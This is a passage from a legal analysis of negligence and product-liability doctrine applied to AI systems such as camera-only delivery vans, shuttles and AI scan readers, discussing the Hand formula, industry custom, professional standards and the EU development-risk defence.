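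Some people cannot use even an obvious warning. In *Haley v London Electricity Board* (1965), the House of Lords held the board liable to a blind man who tripped over a hammer it had propped up to guard a trench. A sighted person would have seen the hammer, but the board should have expected blind people on a London pavement.

Accidents that are rare on any one trip become predictable over enough trips. In *Bolton v Stone* (1951), a batsman hit a ball almost 100 yards, out of a cricket ground and into the road, where it injured Bessie Stone outside her house. Balls had gone over the fence about six times in roughly three decades. The House of Lords ruled for the club because the chance of a ball hitting anybody was so small. The shuttle's chance of injuring someone on a trip without glare is also tiny, at 1 in 250,000. But the fleet makes 960,000 such trips a year, so its operator should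 expect about four injuries annually and would struggle to argue that the next one was a remote possibility.

Scale also affects which precaution is worth taking. If the sensor costs $3 million regardless of fleet size, a company with a quarter as many shuttles would pay that sum to avoid $1.8 million of harm. It would do better to suspend its glare trips, at $150 a trip. The sensor becomes the better choice at about 580,000 trips a year. Scale matters much less for equipment that the company has to buy for each vehicle.

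Repeated incidents may show that the company's estimate of P was wrong. Suppose it believed that one glare trip in 25,000 would injure somebody. It would then expect 0.4 injuries in the first 10,000 glare trips. If there were four, the company should stop relying on the estimate, because the chance of four or more would be less than 1 in 1,000 if the estimate were right. English law is severe on defendants who carry on despite repeated incidents. In *Miller v Jackson* (1977), cricket balls kept landing on neighbouring houses and gardens. Lord Justice Geoffrey Lane considered the club negligent each time a ball did damage, because everyone knew that it would happen again.

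### How English judges weigh risk

Bolton v Stone also shows that English reasoning can depart from the arithmetic. Lord Reid thought the club could ignore the risk only because it was extremely small, and he thought the case was close to the borderline. He did not think the difficulty of precautions should count. If cricket created a substantial risk on that ground, he wrote, nobody should play it there. On that approach, a company whose shuttles injure 16 people a year in glare could not defend itself by proving how much its passengers valued the trips.

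Fifteen years later Lord Reid gave cost a larger role, in the Privy Council's *Overseas Tankship v. Miller Steamship Co. (Wagon Mound No. 2)*. A ship's engineers had carelessly let furnace oil spill into Sydney Harbour. Hot metal from welding probably set it alight, and the fire damaged two other ships. The chance of a fire was small because that kind of oil was very hard to ignite on water, but stopping the spill would have cost nothing and saved valuable oil. The Privy Council held that a reasonable person neglects a small but real risk only for a valid reason, such as considerable expense. A shuttle company that could avoid the glare at no cost by taking a parallel street would have no such reason to neglect the risk.

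Gilles (2002), in *The Emergence of Cost-Benefit Balancing in English Negligence Law*, found that even English judges who compare costs and benefits often require a precaution unless its cost is disproportionately greater than its benefit. Other judges imagine what a reasonable person would have done. Suppose no sensor existed and a glare trip were worth $220. Suspension would then cost $8.8 million and avoid $8 million of harm. The Hand formula would let the shuttles run, but a judge applying the disproportion test might not, because a 10% gap hardly looks disproportionate.

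Section 1 of the Compensation Act 2006 lets a court consider whether requiring a precaution might prevent a desirable activity. This could help a company resist a demand to suspend its service, but it would help much less against a demand for a cheap warning.

English judges also take numbers into account. In the Battersea Park case, the county court judge said that statistics about how many matches were played did not really matter, and the High Court treated this as an error. The park had at least 10 million visits a year, and its chief parks officer, who had worked for the council since 1989, knew of no similar injury in the borough.

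### Objections to the arithmetic

Hand himself came to doubt that anyone could calculate negligence. Two years after the barge case, in the Second Circuit's *Moisan v. Loftus* (1949), which concerned a truck that skidded on ice, he wrote that statistics on probability were never available and that attempts to quantify negligence were "illusory". At most, he thought, such attempts could show which factor mattered in a given case.

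A shuttle fleet's operator can estimate risk better than a truck driver could in 1949, because the operator can count trips and injuries. The estimates are still uncertain. Sixteen injuries in a year are compatible with a long-run rate of about 9 to 26, which puts the expected loss on a glare trip between roughly $115 and $325. If suspending a trip costs $60, suspension is justified throughout that range. If it costs $150, suspension may or may not be justified, but the sensor pays for itself if there would otherwise be at least seven glare injuries a year. The operator of a new system with no record is much closer to the position of Hand's truck driver, and has a stronger reason to restrict the system until there is some evidence.

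Many people are more troubled by putting a price on injury. An average of $500,000 could obscure a few deaths among many broken wrists. Suppose one injury in twenty is a death, valued at $13 million, close to the figure US transport regulators use. The average loss then rises to about $1.1 million. Suspension is still best when a trip is worth $60, and the sensor is still best at $150, but a trip worth $300 no longer justifies driving into glare without the sensor.

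Some losses are hard to price. In *McCarty v. Pheasant Run* (1987), Judge Richard Posner applied the Hand formula and refused to hold a hotel liable to a guest whose attacker had come in through an unlocked door. Brenner Johnson (2020), in *McCarty v. Pheasant Run, Inc., 826 F.2d 1554 (7th Cir. 1987)*, wrote an imagined dissent arguing that the formula undervalues the loss of personal autonomy in sexual violence. That is a good reason to distrust a narrow measure of L, the formula's term for the size of the loss, but a weaker reason to avoid comparing precautions, because a company that refuses to price a loss still has to choose which precautions to take.

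A deeper objection is that the formula ignores who gains and who gets hurt. Wright (2003), in *Hand, Posner, and the Myth of the "Hand Formula"*, argues that most people think it unjust to impose a substantial risk on others for one's own benefit, even if the benefit is larger than the expected harm. Here, the shuttle company and its passengers collect the $60, while the pedestrian bears much of the $200. The English requirement of disproportion reduces this problem but does not remove it. However, the law cannot simply forbid risks to non-passengers, because then nobody could drive.

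Wright also denies that courts use the formula much in practice. By July 2002, federal appeals courts had cited the barge case only 57 times. Almost half of those citations came from Posner's court, the Seventh Circuit, and standard jury instructions hardly ever included the formula. A writer in the JOLT Digest, a Harvard publication on law and technology, nevertheless claims that courts often rely on it, and applies it to badly supervised AI. Wright's count makes "often" hard to accept. But the ideas behind the formula have spread more widely than the formula itself. Perry (2001), in *Cost-Benefit Analysis and the Negligence Standard*, discusses a draft Restatement, the American Law Institute's summary of case law, that based reasonable care on essentially the same factors. And whatever a jury may hear later, a company still has to decide whether to send out its shuttles tonight.

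Juries may punish a company for weighing safety against cost, though. In 1999 a Los Angeles jury awarded $4.8 billion in punitive damages against General Motors over burns to passengers in a Chevrolet Malibu. According to Viscusi's *Corporate Risk Analysis*, the jury did so partly because the company had compared the risk of fires with the cost of changing the design. When Viscusi tested almost 500 people eligible for jury service, even a sound analysis did not make them less likely to award punitive damages. Companies that valued life more highly faced larger awards, because jurors used the higher figure as an anchor. MacCoun, in *The Costs and Benefits of Letting Juries Punish Corporations*, was not surprised by this, given the outrage when people learned that Ford had rejected an $11 safety change to each Pinto.

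Jurors may misjudge risk most in cases involving known blind spots. In Viscusi's *Jurors, Judges, and the Mistreatment of Risk by the Courts*, jurors made their largest errors in cases with a low probability of a large loss, while state judges did better. Marchant (2020) expects juries to be especially harsh on autonomous vehicles that hurt people despite promises of greater safety.

These findings give companies an incentive not to write the analysis, which is bad for safety because a company that never compares its precautions is more likely to settle for the cheap warning. Viscusi, in *Punitive Damages*, found that awards varied with how the company's reasoning was presented to jurors. But however it presented its reasoning, a shuttle company that bought the sensor and kept running because each glare trip was worth $150 would still have a document in its files predicting 1.6 glare injuries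 a year.

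## Industry custom and the T.J. Hooper rule

The company whose van hit the woman at sunset may skip the arithmetic and argue that it did what everyone else in the business does. If every delivery company in the city runs camera-only vans until dark, the company was following custom, meaning what an industry or profession usually does. The leading American answer to that argument comes from *The T.J. Hooper*, a lawsuit over two bargeloads of coal.

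### Two tugs that missed the forecast

On March 7, 1928, the tugs T.J. Hooper and Montrose left Hampton Roads, Virginia, heading north, each towing three barges of coal. Around midnight on March 8, in fair weather, they passed the Delaware breakwater, the only refuge before New York. A gale caught them near Atlantic City the next day, and the last barge in each tow sank on March 10.

Four other tugs with similar tows had left at about the same time, and all four took shelter behind the breakwater. Three of their masters testified that they had heard radio forecasts of strengthening easterly winds. In *The T.J. Hooper*, the trial judge, Coxe (1931), was satisfied that those three tugs would not have stopped without the forecasts. The fourth master did not testify, so Coxe made no finding about his reasons. The Hooper and the Montrose received no forecasts. Each carried a radio that belonged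 to its master, but the Hooper's was practically useless and the Montrose's was a home-made set in poor order.

Coxe held that the tugs' owner had a duty to supply working radios, largely because other tugs had them. One master said 90% of coastwise tugs did, and Coxe found the practice almost universal.

On appeal, Hand (1932), in *The T.J. Hooper*, reached the same result but rejected the finding of a general custom among owners. He thought that description unfair because only one towing company supplied radios itself and many of the radios belonged to the masters. He therefore had to consider whether the lack of a custom excused the defendant. He wrote that reasonable prudence is usually common prudence, but that "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting new devices, and that courts must ultimately decide what prudence requires.

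Hand found "no custom at all" about radios, since some tugs had them and some did not. Because some owners had thought the device necessary, the court could at least say that they were right. The decision therefore covers a divided industry, and its most famous sentence, about a whole calling, goes further than the case required. Carmakers are similarly divided, with some fitting radar or lidar (which measures distance with laser pulses) alongside cameras and others relying on cameras alone.

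A split in industry practice can't be enough by itself, or the most cautious firm would set the standard for everyone. Hand relied on the facts that radios were available, inexpensive and reasonably reliable "if kept up", and that a working set would have prevented the loss because both masters would probably have taken shelter. He added that tugs pulling half a mile of heavy barges could barely manoeuvre and had no other way to learn of dangerous weather ahead. His treatment of cost was a little loose, because he wrote in 1932 that a suitable set could "now" be bought cheaply, but the price that mattered was the one in March 1928.

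The evidence on causation was unusually good because three tugs with similar loads had faced the same weather, heard a forecast and taken shelter at the breakwater. The comparison was still imperfect, since two of the masters admitted that seeing other tugs head there had influenced them.

### What companies usually do and what they know

Hand was applying an old rule. One of the cases he cited was *Texas and Pacific Railway Company v. Behymer* (Holmes, 1903). In Texas in 1899, a brakeman named Behymer climbed on top of some icy freight cars because his conductor told him to. The engine picked up the cars and then stopped sharply. Behymer lost his balance, caught his trousers on a projecting nail and fell between the cars. The railway wanted the case to depend on whether it had handled the train in the usual way. Holmes rejected that test, writing that "what usually is done may be evidence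 of what ought to be done," but that reasonable prudence sets the standard.

Holmes accepted that freight trains jerk and that people ordinarily can't complain about it. But the "particular and known condition" of this train made a sudden stop obviously dangerous to anyone on the roof, so a jury could find that the railway had a duty to stop gently. This case fits a known blind spot better than the tug case does, because the railway only had to behave differently when it knew about the ice, not install a new device. The delivery company could likewise keep its vans off the road when it knew the sun would be low.

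English law also expects more care from a defendant that knows more about a risk. In *Stokes v Guest, Keen and Nettlefold* (1968), a factory worker died of cancer after years of contact with oil. The judge said that an employer may generally follow recognised practice unless it is clearly bad, but that one that knows more than average about a risk may have to take more than average precautions. A delivery company that has read the manufacturer's test results therefore can't rely on the practice of competitors that haven't read them.

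Custom can help the injured person too. In July 1976 Vincent Trimarco, a tenant in New York, was sliding open the glass door of his bathtub when it shattered and cut him badly. The door was ordinary glass, which looked the same as safety glass. The landlords' own manager agreed that since at least 1965 landlords had customarily used safety glass or plastic when installing shower enclosures.

In *Trimarco v. Klein*, New York's highest court (Fuchsberg, 1982) held that the evidence of custom was strong enough to support the jury's award, which an intermediate court had thrown out. Such evidence shows that a precaution is practical and that the defendant had a chance to learn about it. The custom need not be universal, but the jury must still decide whether it is reasonable. The court ordered a new trial, however, because the jury had heard about a safety-glass statute that did not cover doors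 already in place.

Fuchsberg let the jury consider whether an old door, once acceptable, was no longer so because safety glass was cheap and increasingly used. The same reasoning applies to AI, so a van that met industry custom when the company bought it may fall below the standard of care while still in service.

### Doctors and other professionals

Doctors are the main exception to the T.J. Hooper rule. Pearson, in *The Role of Custom in Medical Malpractice Cases*, called it a "well-nigh universal" American rule that doctors are not negligent if they use the skill and care common among reputable, average practitioners. In effect, the profession sets its own test, which Hand had said a calling could never do.

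The Washington Supreme Court broke with that rule in a case about glaucoma, an eye disease that can destroy sight before the patient notices. Barbara Helling had been seeing the same two ophthalmologists since 1959, but they did not test her eye pressure until October 1968, when she was 32 and had already lost most of her field of vision. Experts on both sides agreed that the profession did not routinely test people under 40, because only about 1 in 25,000 of them had the disease. *Helling v. Carey* (Hunter, 1974) nevertheless held the doctors negligent as a matter of law, leaving the jury to decide only damages. The test was simple, harmless and relatively inexpensive, and it could have saved her sight.

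Hunter compares the cost of one test with the loss of one woman's sight, but the doctors did not know which patient had the disease and would have had to test about 25,000 people to find one case. At an assumed $5 a test, that comes to $125,000, before any repeat tests or false alarms. Saving someone's sight may well be worth that much, but the court never made that comparison. Justice Utter, concurring, thought it illogical to call the doctors careless when they had taken all the precautions their profession commonly prescribed. In his view, the court was really imposing something close to strict liability.

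The state legislature reacted in 1975 with a bill meant to restore the old rule. The original text referred to the skill and care "practiced" by others in the profession, but the final version said "possessed". Horowitz (1979), in *Gates v. Jensen*, relied on that change to hold that the Helling rule had survived, since ophthalmologists possessed the skill to perform simple tests whether or not they usually performed them. The dissent called the result "absolutely contrary" to the legislature's mandate, which seems right given the bill's stated purpose.

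In *Harris v. Groth*, the Washington Supreme Court later acknowledged that *Helling* had broken with the traditional rule. According to LexPlug's summary, the court read the words "reasonably prudent" in another statute as adopting *Helling*'s approach. Courts in other states have mostly declined to follow *Helling*.

The facts of *Gates* make a better model for known blind spots. Elisabeth Gates was 54 and so short-sighted that her risk of glaucoma was doubled, and her first pressure readings were borderline. Her doctor knew all this but did not dilate her pupils or test her field of vision. Horowitz limited the duty to do further tests to cases where earlier ones were inconclusive or some abnormality had raised a "red flag of warning". This keeps costs down because doctors need to do extra tests only on patients they already have reason to worry about. The evidence also made the pressure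 test look less reliable than the *Helling* court had thought, since readings in early glaucoma can swing between normal and abnormal within a day.

English law protects professionals through *Bolam v Friern Hospital Management Committee* (1957). John Bolam broke bones in his hips during electroconvulsive therapy, which his doctors gave without a muscle relaxant. The judge told the jury that a doctor is not negligent if a responsible body of doctors accepts the practice as proper, even if other doctors disagree, and the jury found for the hospital. In *Bolitho v City and Hackney Health Authority* (1997), the House of Lords added that the supporting opinion must have a logical basis, which requires the experts to have weighed the risks against the benefits. The expert opinion in *Bolitho* passed this test, and judges rarely find that expert opinion fails it.

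A radiologist who uses AI may be able to rely on these rules, but a delivery company can't. In *An Initial Assessment of Standards in Technology Tort Litigation*, Hurwitz and Lu (2026) doubt that courts will defer to AI engineers as they do to doctors, because engineers do not belong to a licensed profession that polices itself. *Bolitho* limits deference even to doctors. If a hospital knows that its AI scan reader misses disease in a certain type of patient, experts who defend using it on those patients will have to explain how they took this flaw into account.

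### Epstein's defence of custom

In *The Path to the T. J. Hooper*, Epstein (1992) argues that courts should give custom much more weight when the parties have a contract or some other consensual relationship. A towing company that takes too few precautions loses customers or has to charge less, while one that takes wasteful precautions costs too much. Practices that survive years of such dealings reflect more knowledge of costs and risks than a judge can learn from one accident. On this view, Coxe's method was better than Hand's because Coxe looked for the industry's practice and enforced it. In *The Many Faces of Fault in Contract Law*, Epstein (2010) adds that Hand's discussion of custom is often ignored in favour of his formula.

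Helling lends this some support. Ophthalmologists had chosen to start testing for glaucoma at 40 because 2 to 3% of people over that age had it, and a court replaced their judgement with its own after hearing one patient's case.

But Epstein's argument for custom is much weaker when the parties haven't dealt with each other. The barge owner had a contract with the tugs' owner and could have insisted on radios. The woman on the crossing never dealt with the delivery company, whose customers may even get cheaper parcels if it skimps on her safety. The argument is also weaker when one side knows more than the other, because a shuttle passenger can't demand a discount for a blind spot the operator hasn't disclosed.

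Custom is also less valuable when a technology is new because, as Hurwitz and Lu point out, much of its value comes from accumulated learning, which takes time. Epstein does not defend every custom either. His *Some Reflections on Custom in the IP Universe*, a short response to an article on intellectual property, distinguishes dubious customs from useful ones. A custom of running camera-only vans into a low sun would be only a few years old, and the pedestrians it endangers would have had no say in it.

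### Would a second sensor meet Hand's conditions?

Radar was available to carmakers, since Tesla used it until 2021, but Elon Musk disputes whether radar with good enough resolution was available. Dated supplier catalogues and the equipment on rival cars would help settle that. Cost should be fairly easy to prove from quotations, provided they include installation, software and upkeep as well as the part. Retrofitting a sensor may cost far more than fitting the same one in a new van.

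Reliability is a harder question, because Musk's complaint that ordinary radar made Tesla's system less safe has a serious engineering argument behind it. Such radar produces a coarse picture, in which a metal sign or an overpass can look like a stopped car. When the radar reports an obstacle and the camera shows a clear road, the software has to choose between them. The car may hit someone if the software wrongly relies on the camera, or brake hard in front of a lorry if it wrongly relies on the radar. Each extra sensor also needs calibration and takes up engineers' time that could have gone into improving the cameras.

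The harm these conflicts cause depends on how the software handles them. The delivery company's vans pass 10,000 pedestrians a year against a low sun, and the cameras miss 500 of them. Suppose the company adds a radar that misses 1 pedestrian in 10 in any light, and that the two sensors' errors are unrelated.

| Rule for braking in low sun | Share of pedestrians missed | Missed a year |
|---|---|---|
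| Camera alone | 5% | 500 |
| Only if both sensors detect someone | 14.5% | 1,450 |
| If either sensor detects someone | 0.5% | 50 |

A badly chosen rule almost triples the misses, while a better one prevents nine in ten of them but stops the van for every false alarm from the radar. If the fleet drives 10 million kilometres a year and the radar causes three false stops per 10,000 kilometres, that adds 3,000 stops a year. But the company knows that the cameras are weak in low sun, which accounts for about 1% of the distance. If it relies on the radar only then, it adds about 30 false stops and still avoids 450 misses.

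Real sensors would do less well than this, because their errors overlap. A pedestrian who steps out from behind a parked lorry is hidden from both sensors. The best evidence would come from driving the same van into the sun along the same streets, with the radar on and off, and counting misses and false stops. The test would need the best available software, because poor results with a crude rule would show only that the rule was bad.

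Engineers could reconstruct a particular crash and measure how early radar would have detected the pedestrian, to find out whether it would have prevented the collision. Records of fleets with and without radar would also help, but those fleets probably differ in software, speeds and routes too, so the comparison would be less reliable than the one between the tugs.

Hand's remark about keeping radios in working order also applies here. The Hooper and the Montrose had radios that did not work. A company that lets its vans' radar drift out of alignment, or switches it off to stop false alarms, is in much the same position as the tugs' owner.

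Even if the company wins the argument about radar, it still has to explain why the vans were out at sunset. Hand stressed that the tugs could learn of the danger only by radio, but the delivery company already knows which hours and streets are dangerous.

### Voluntary standards as evidence

Industries also write their practices down. NIST, the US standards agency, publishes a voluntary framework for managing AI risks, and ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for how organisations manage AI. A deployer may hope that following them will protect it in court.

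Hurwitz and Lu surveyed reported American cases about technology and found that compliance with a standard almost never settled the matter, and non-compliance rarely did on its own. Courts ask what a party is using the standard to prove, whether it applies to this defendant and this risk, and whether it reflects what people knew at the time. Many disputes are about expert witnesses. A judge may exclude an expert who mentions a standard without explaining how it applies.

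The survey is preliminary and covers a fairly small sample. Its text was drafted with the help of ChatGPT, and one footnote attributes to Hand a phrase that does not appear in his opinion, so the citations need checking. But its main finding agrees with what Holmes, Hand and Fuchsberg wrote.

In *Benavides*, for example, the judge let Tesla cite SAE J3016, an engineering body's scale of driving automation, as evidence that its system required a driver's constant supervision. The jury still found against Tesla.

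AI standards may carry less weight than older engineering standards because they were written with little experience of accidents to draw on. Many also describe procedures rather than performance. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate could help the delivery company show that it had a system for identifying risks, but not that its vans could detect pedestrians at sunset. If that system had flagged the problem and nobody had acted, its records would support the woman's case. Courts can also treat a company's departure from its own safety policy as evidence of negligence.

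Legislatures can give standards more force. Some American states presume that a product that meets certain standards is not defective, and a few statutes make compliance practically conclusive for narrow categories. Under Article 40 of the EU AI Act, systems that meet recognised European standards are presumed to satisfy the Act's corresponding requirements. That presumption concerns compliance with the Act, so its effect on an injured person's claim depends on national law.

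English judges have sometimes let employers rely on an official code. In *Baker v Quantum Clothing* (2011), a majority of the UK Supreme Court held that ordinary employers could follow a government code's 90-decibel noise limit until the late 1980s, although noise below that limit could also damage hearing. A deployer could make the same argument about an AI standard, but the standard would not help much if it did not cover glare. Under *Stokes*, knowing more than its competitors would still count against the deployer.

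### When not using AI is the careless choice

Hand's reasoning can also favour using AI. If a system prevents harm better than people do, a hospital or company that refuses to use it may resemble a tug owner without a radio. Something similar happened with X-rays. Röntgen demonstrated them in 1895, and by 1897 American courts had begun to admit X-ray pictures as evidence. According to Hurwitz and Lu's history, surgeons were soon advised to use X-rays in difficult cases, if only to protect themselves.

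The strongest recent evidence comes from a study Microsoft published in *Science* in October 2026. Microsoft's diagnostic system, MAI-DxO, and generalist physicians worked through simulated cases by asking questions and ordering tests. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (October 2026) reports that on very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, the system was right 83% of the time and physicians with reference materials 36%. On more typical emergency cases, the system scored 80% and the physicians 47%.

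Those figures would help a patient prove causation. Physicians got 53% of the emergency cases wrong, and the system got 20% wrong. Even if the physicians also missed every case the system missed, the system would still have been right in 33 of every 53 cases they missed, or 62%. The same calculation gives a minimum of 73% for the hard cases. A patient with a missed diagnosis could therefore argue that the system would more likely than not have caught it. She would still have to show that her case resembled those in the study and that her doctor would have followed the system's advice.

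Many AI safety devices prevent too small a share of accidents for a plaintiff to show, from that figure alone, that the missing device would probably have prevented her injury. Automatic brakes that cut pedestrian crashes by 27% are well worth having, but without more evidence about the crash, a pedestrian hit by a van that lacked them would probably have been hit anyway.

Hand's other conditions are harder to meet. Simulated cases do not show how a system performs with frightened patients and incomplete records, and a hospital can't be negligent for failing to use a system it cannot obtain. In most American states, a doctor could also point out that colleagues do not use AI for diagnosis, though that defence gets weaker as more of them do. If many doctors consult AI on their own phones, Coxe might call it a custom, since he counted the masters' private radios, but Hand might not until hospitals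 supplied the AI.

A court's decision that a hospital should have adopted an AI scan reader would not mean that the hospital may use it on every scan. Suppose 10,000 scans show a disease, and 200 of them come from patients with metal implants. Doctors miss the disease in 8% of the scans without implants and 10% of the scans with them. The AI misses it in 4% of the scans without implants and 30% of the scans with them.

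| Who reads the scans | Ordinary cases missed | Implant cases missed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors read all | 784 | 20 | 804 |
| AI reads all | 392 | 60 | 452 |
| AI reads ordinary scans, doctors read implant scans | 392 | 20 | 412 |

Adopting the AI prevents 352 missed diagnoses, which is a good reason for the hospital to have bought it. But that doesn't justify the hospital's treatment of patients with implants, because sending their scans to a doctor would have prevented another 40 misses without giving up any of the benefit. If doctors' time is scarce, the hospital can count the time needed to read the implant scans, but not the 352 diagnoses, since it wouldn't lose them by having doctors read those scans.

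The hospital's position is better if nobody can predict which scans the AI will misread. It then has to choose between using doctors for everyone and using AI for everyone, and the AI misses fewer cases (452 versus 804). Once somebody documents that the AI misreads scans with implants, the hospital can separate those scans from the rest.

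## The state-of-the-art defence

The maker of the delivery company's vans may argue that they were "state of the art" when it sold them. The phrase can mean that the vans matched what the rest of the industry was making, that nobody could then have built a safer van at a sensible cost, or that nobody could then have known about the danger. The American Law Institute's Restatement (Third) of Products Liability (1998) calls the confusion between such meanings unfortunate.

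If the maker's tests showed before the sale that the vans fail to detect pedestrians against a low sun, the maker cannot argue that the danger was unknowable. It can still argue that no safer van was feasible, because engineers often understand a weakness years before they can fix it. It can also point out that competitors' vans had the same weakness, but that is only evidence of custom, and weak evidence if the competitors never ran the tests.

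### Whether a safer van was possible

Under section 2(b) of the Restatement, a design is defective if a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the foreseeable risks and leaving it out made the product "not reasonably safe". Many American states use this test or a similar one, though some also let claimants rely on what ordinary consumers expect. The woman would have to describe the design the maker should have used and show that it was practical by the time of sale. She would not have to find a competitor that sold such a van. But the alternative has to be safer overall, so radar would not count if it caused as much injury through false braking as it prevented.

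The result can depend on when the van was sold. Suppose a second sensor would prevent $3,000 of injuries over a van's working life, and fitting one at the factory cost $8,000 in 2022 but $1,000 in 2026. On cost alone, a van sold without the sensor in 2022 passes the test and an identical van sold in 2026 fails it, even if both hit someone on the same day.

*Boatland of Houston v. Bailey* (1980) shows how easy it is to confuse feasibility with custom. Samuel Bailey died in 1973 when his fishing boat hit a stump and threw him into the water, where the propeller struck him. His family argued that the boat should have had a kill switch, which stops the engine if the driver leaves the controls. The jury found for Boatland, the seller, and the Texas Supreme Court upheld the verdict, holding that the jury could hear evidence that such switches were not available when Boatland sold the boat. The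 court distinguished this from evidence of custom because the limits on what an industry can do at the time affect whether a safer design is feasible.

The inventor of one kill switch, which used a cord running from the driver to a device on the ignition key, had testified that it needed no technical breakthrough. Justice Campbell, dissenting, wrote that the idea was cheap, practical and seventy years old, and that the majority had confused what the industry did with what it knew how to do. That objection seems strong, because if the parts exist and nobody has bothered to put them together, the finished product's absence from the shops is weak evidence that it isn't feasible.

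A van maker would face the same objection over radar, which carmakers had combined with cameras for years. The maker would do better to argue that nobody yet had software that could reliably resolve conflicting readings from the two sensors. Even if it proves that, the woman can propose an alternative that doesn't require better perception, such as a van programmed not to drive into a low sun.

### Dangers that nobody could have known about

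In *Beshada v. Johns-Manville Products Corp.* (1982), the New Jersey Supreme Court held asbestos companies responsible for failing to warn of asbestos's dangers and refused to let them argue that medical science had not yet discovered those dangers. The court reasoned that the companies could spread the cost of injuries through their prices, that liability would encourage safety research, and that trials about what scientists could have known decades earlier would be expensive and confusing.

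Liability for an undiscoverable danger can't encourage anyone to discover it in time. But research can change what is discoverable. This matters more for AI developers than for most manufacturers, because the developers' own testing largely determines what anyone can know about their systems.

The court retreated two years later in *Feldman v. Lederle Laboratories*, a case brought by Carol Ann Feldman, whose teeth had turned grey after she took an antibiotic as a small child. The court confined *Beshada* to its own circumstances and held that a drug maker had to warn only of dangers it knew about or should have known about. But it would judge the maker as an expert in the field and require it to prove that the information was not reasonably available at the time. This is close to constructive knowledge in negligence, except that the manufacturer has the burden of proof. A van maker could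 hardly prove that about low sun, since an expert in cameras would have thought of it.

Tesla has invoked a Florida statute that covers suits against manufacturers over defective designs. It requires the jury to consider the state of the art and other circumstances at the time of manufacture, "not at the time of loss or injury". The statute does not guarantee that a manufacturer that met the state of the art will win.

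A three-year-old van may run software that its maker updated last month, which makes its date of manufacture harder to identify than a chair's. A claimant could argue that the software that failed to detect her was manufactured last month, while the maker could answer that it manufactured the van only once, three years ago. The claimant's argument seems stronger if her complaint is about the perception software. It would not help her much if her complaint is about missing radar, because the maker chose the sensors when it built the van.

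### The European defence and the journal in Manchuria

The EU's 1985 Product Liability Directive made producers liable, without proof of fault, for injuries caused by defective products. A producer could avoid liability by proving that scientific and technical knowledge, when it put the product into circulation, did not allow anyone to discover the defect. This is usually called the development-risk defence, and member states could leave it out.

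Britain's version, in the Consumer Protection Act 1987, looked more generous because it referred to what a producer of similar products "might be expected to have discovered", which sounds like a negligence test. The European Commission took Britain to court over this wording and lost, because it had not shown that British judges would apply the Act more generously than the directive allowed.

But the Court of Justice interpreted the defence strictly in that case, *Commission v United Kingdom* (1997). Producers are judged against the most advanced knowledge, regardless of industry practice or what they actually knew. The only limit is that the knowledge must have been accessible. Advocate General Tesauro, who advised the court, gave the example of a researcher in Manchuria who publishes in Chinese in a local journal. A European producer could not reasonably be expected to find that study.

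A paper posted online in English is accessible immediately, which makes the European rule much stricter than negligence. The warehouse that relied on AI to count people near a crane could be excused for missing a three-day-old paper, but a developer that first put the system on the market that day could not defend itself by saying the paper was new. The results of a rival's secret tests would not count as accessible, because nobody outside that company could have read them.

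Publication may not matter, because the producer has to prove that nobody could have discovered the defect, which is much harder than proving that nobody had. If a hundred test drives into low sun would have revealed the problem, it was discoverable whether or not anyone made those drives.

The defence is more likely to succeed where a failure needs an unusual combination of conditions. For example, 50 kinds of clothing, 20 kinds of street lamp, 10 kinds of weather and 10 camera angles make 100,000 combinations, and testing each one a hundred times would take 10 million runs. A maker could argue that no method then known could have searched them all. The claimant could reply that a test of the right combination would have found the problem, and that the cost of testing is a question for negligence law. The strict reading in *Commission v United Kingdom* favours the claimant, but no court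 seems to have decided the point for AI.

### Infected blood and missed pedestrians

In *A v National Blood Authority* (2001), 114 people sued in England because transfusions had infected them with hepatitis C. Doctors had known since the 1970s that some donated blood carried a form of hepatitis that was neither type A nor type B. Researchers identified the virus only in the late 1980s, and Britain began routine screening in September 1991. Until there was a test, nobody could tell an infected bag from a clean one. The suppliers argued that the public could not expect the impossible and that, in any case, nobody could have discovered the defect in a particular bag.

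Mr Justice Burton rejected both arguments. He held that the public was entitled to expect clean blood, because patients had not been told of the risk, and that it was irrelevant whether the suppliers could have avoided that risk. On the development-risk defence, he held that producers who know a type of defect exists supply the product at their own risk, even if they can't tell which items have it.

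Germany's highest civil court had reached a similar result in 1995, in a case about an exploding mineral-water bottle. The court allows the defence for defects in design or instructions but not for manufacturing defects, although no factory can eliminate those entirely, Wagner (2026) explains in *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts*, a statement to a German parliamentary committee. Wagner knows of no German manufacturer that has used the defence successfully in 40 years. A Dutch court did accept it in 1999, for blood infected with HIV too recently for the available tests to detect.

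The delivery company's vans resemble the blood in that their maker knows they miss 1 pedestrian in 20 against the sun but can't say which one. The blood suppliers could not find the bad bags, whereas the maker knows that every van has the weakness, because they all have the same cameras and software. Although the maker can't predict the accident, the defence depends on whether anyone could discover the defect. If Burton was right to refuse the defence for the blood, it should fail more easily for the vans.

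The woman would find it harder to prove that the van was defective in the first place, because a van that misses a pedestrian in glare is working as its maker designed it, whereas an infected bag was not what the supplier meant to provide. English judges in two later cases about artificial hips, *Wilkes v DePuy* (2016) and *Gee v DePuy* (2018), disagreed with Burton and held that courts may consider whether a producer could have avoided a risk. Wagner similarly notes that a product is not defective for lacking a safety technology that nobody has yet developed. The maker could therefore lose on the development-risk defence and still win by showing that people were not entitled to expect a safer van.

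A maker may know only that its vans miss 1 pedestrian in 10,000, and not that most of the people missed are wearing a particular kind of jacket. The blood suppliers knew about the infection before anyone had identified the virus, which suggests that not knowing the cause is no excuse. "Our vans sometimes miss pedestrians" is about as specific as "some of our blood causes hepatitis", so Burton would probably have refused the defence here too. The common knowledge that AI makes mistakes is much vaguer, and if that were enough to rule out the defence, no AI developer could ever use it.

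### The new directive

The 1985 directive barely addressed software that changes after its sale. Its replacement, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), expressly counts software as a product. It covers products first placed on the EU market or put into service after December 8, 2026, and the old directive continues to govern earlier ones. The original wording, "after 9 December", would have left products launched on that day under neither directive, but a correction in May 2026 closed the gap.

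The definition of a manufacturer includes anyone who develops a product for their own use, so a robotaxi company could not argue, as it might in America, that it never sold its driving system. The delivery company is not a manufacturer merely because it bought vans, but it could become one by substantially modifying them outside the maker's control, perhaps by retraining the perception software on its own footage.

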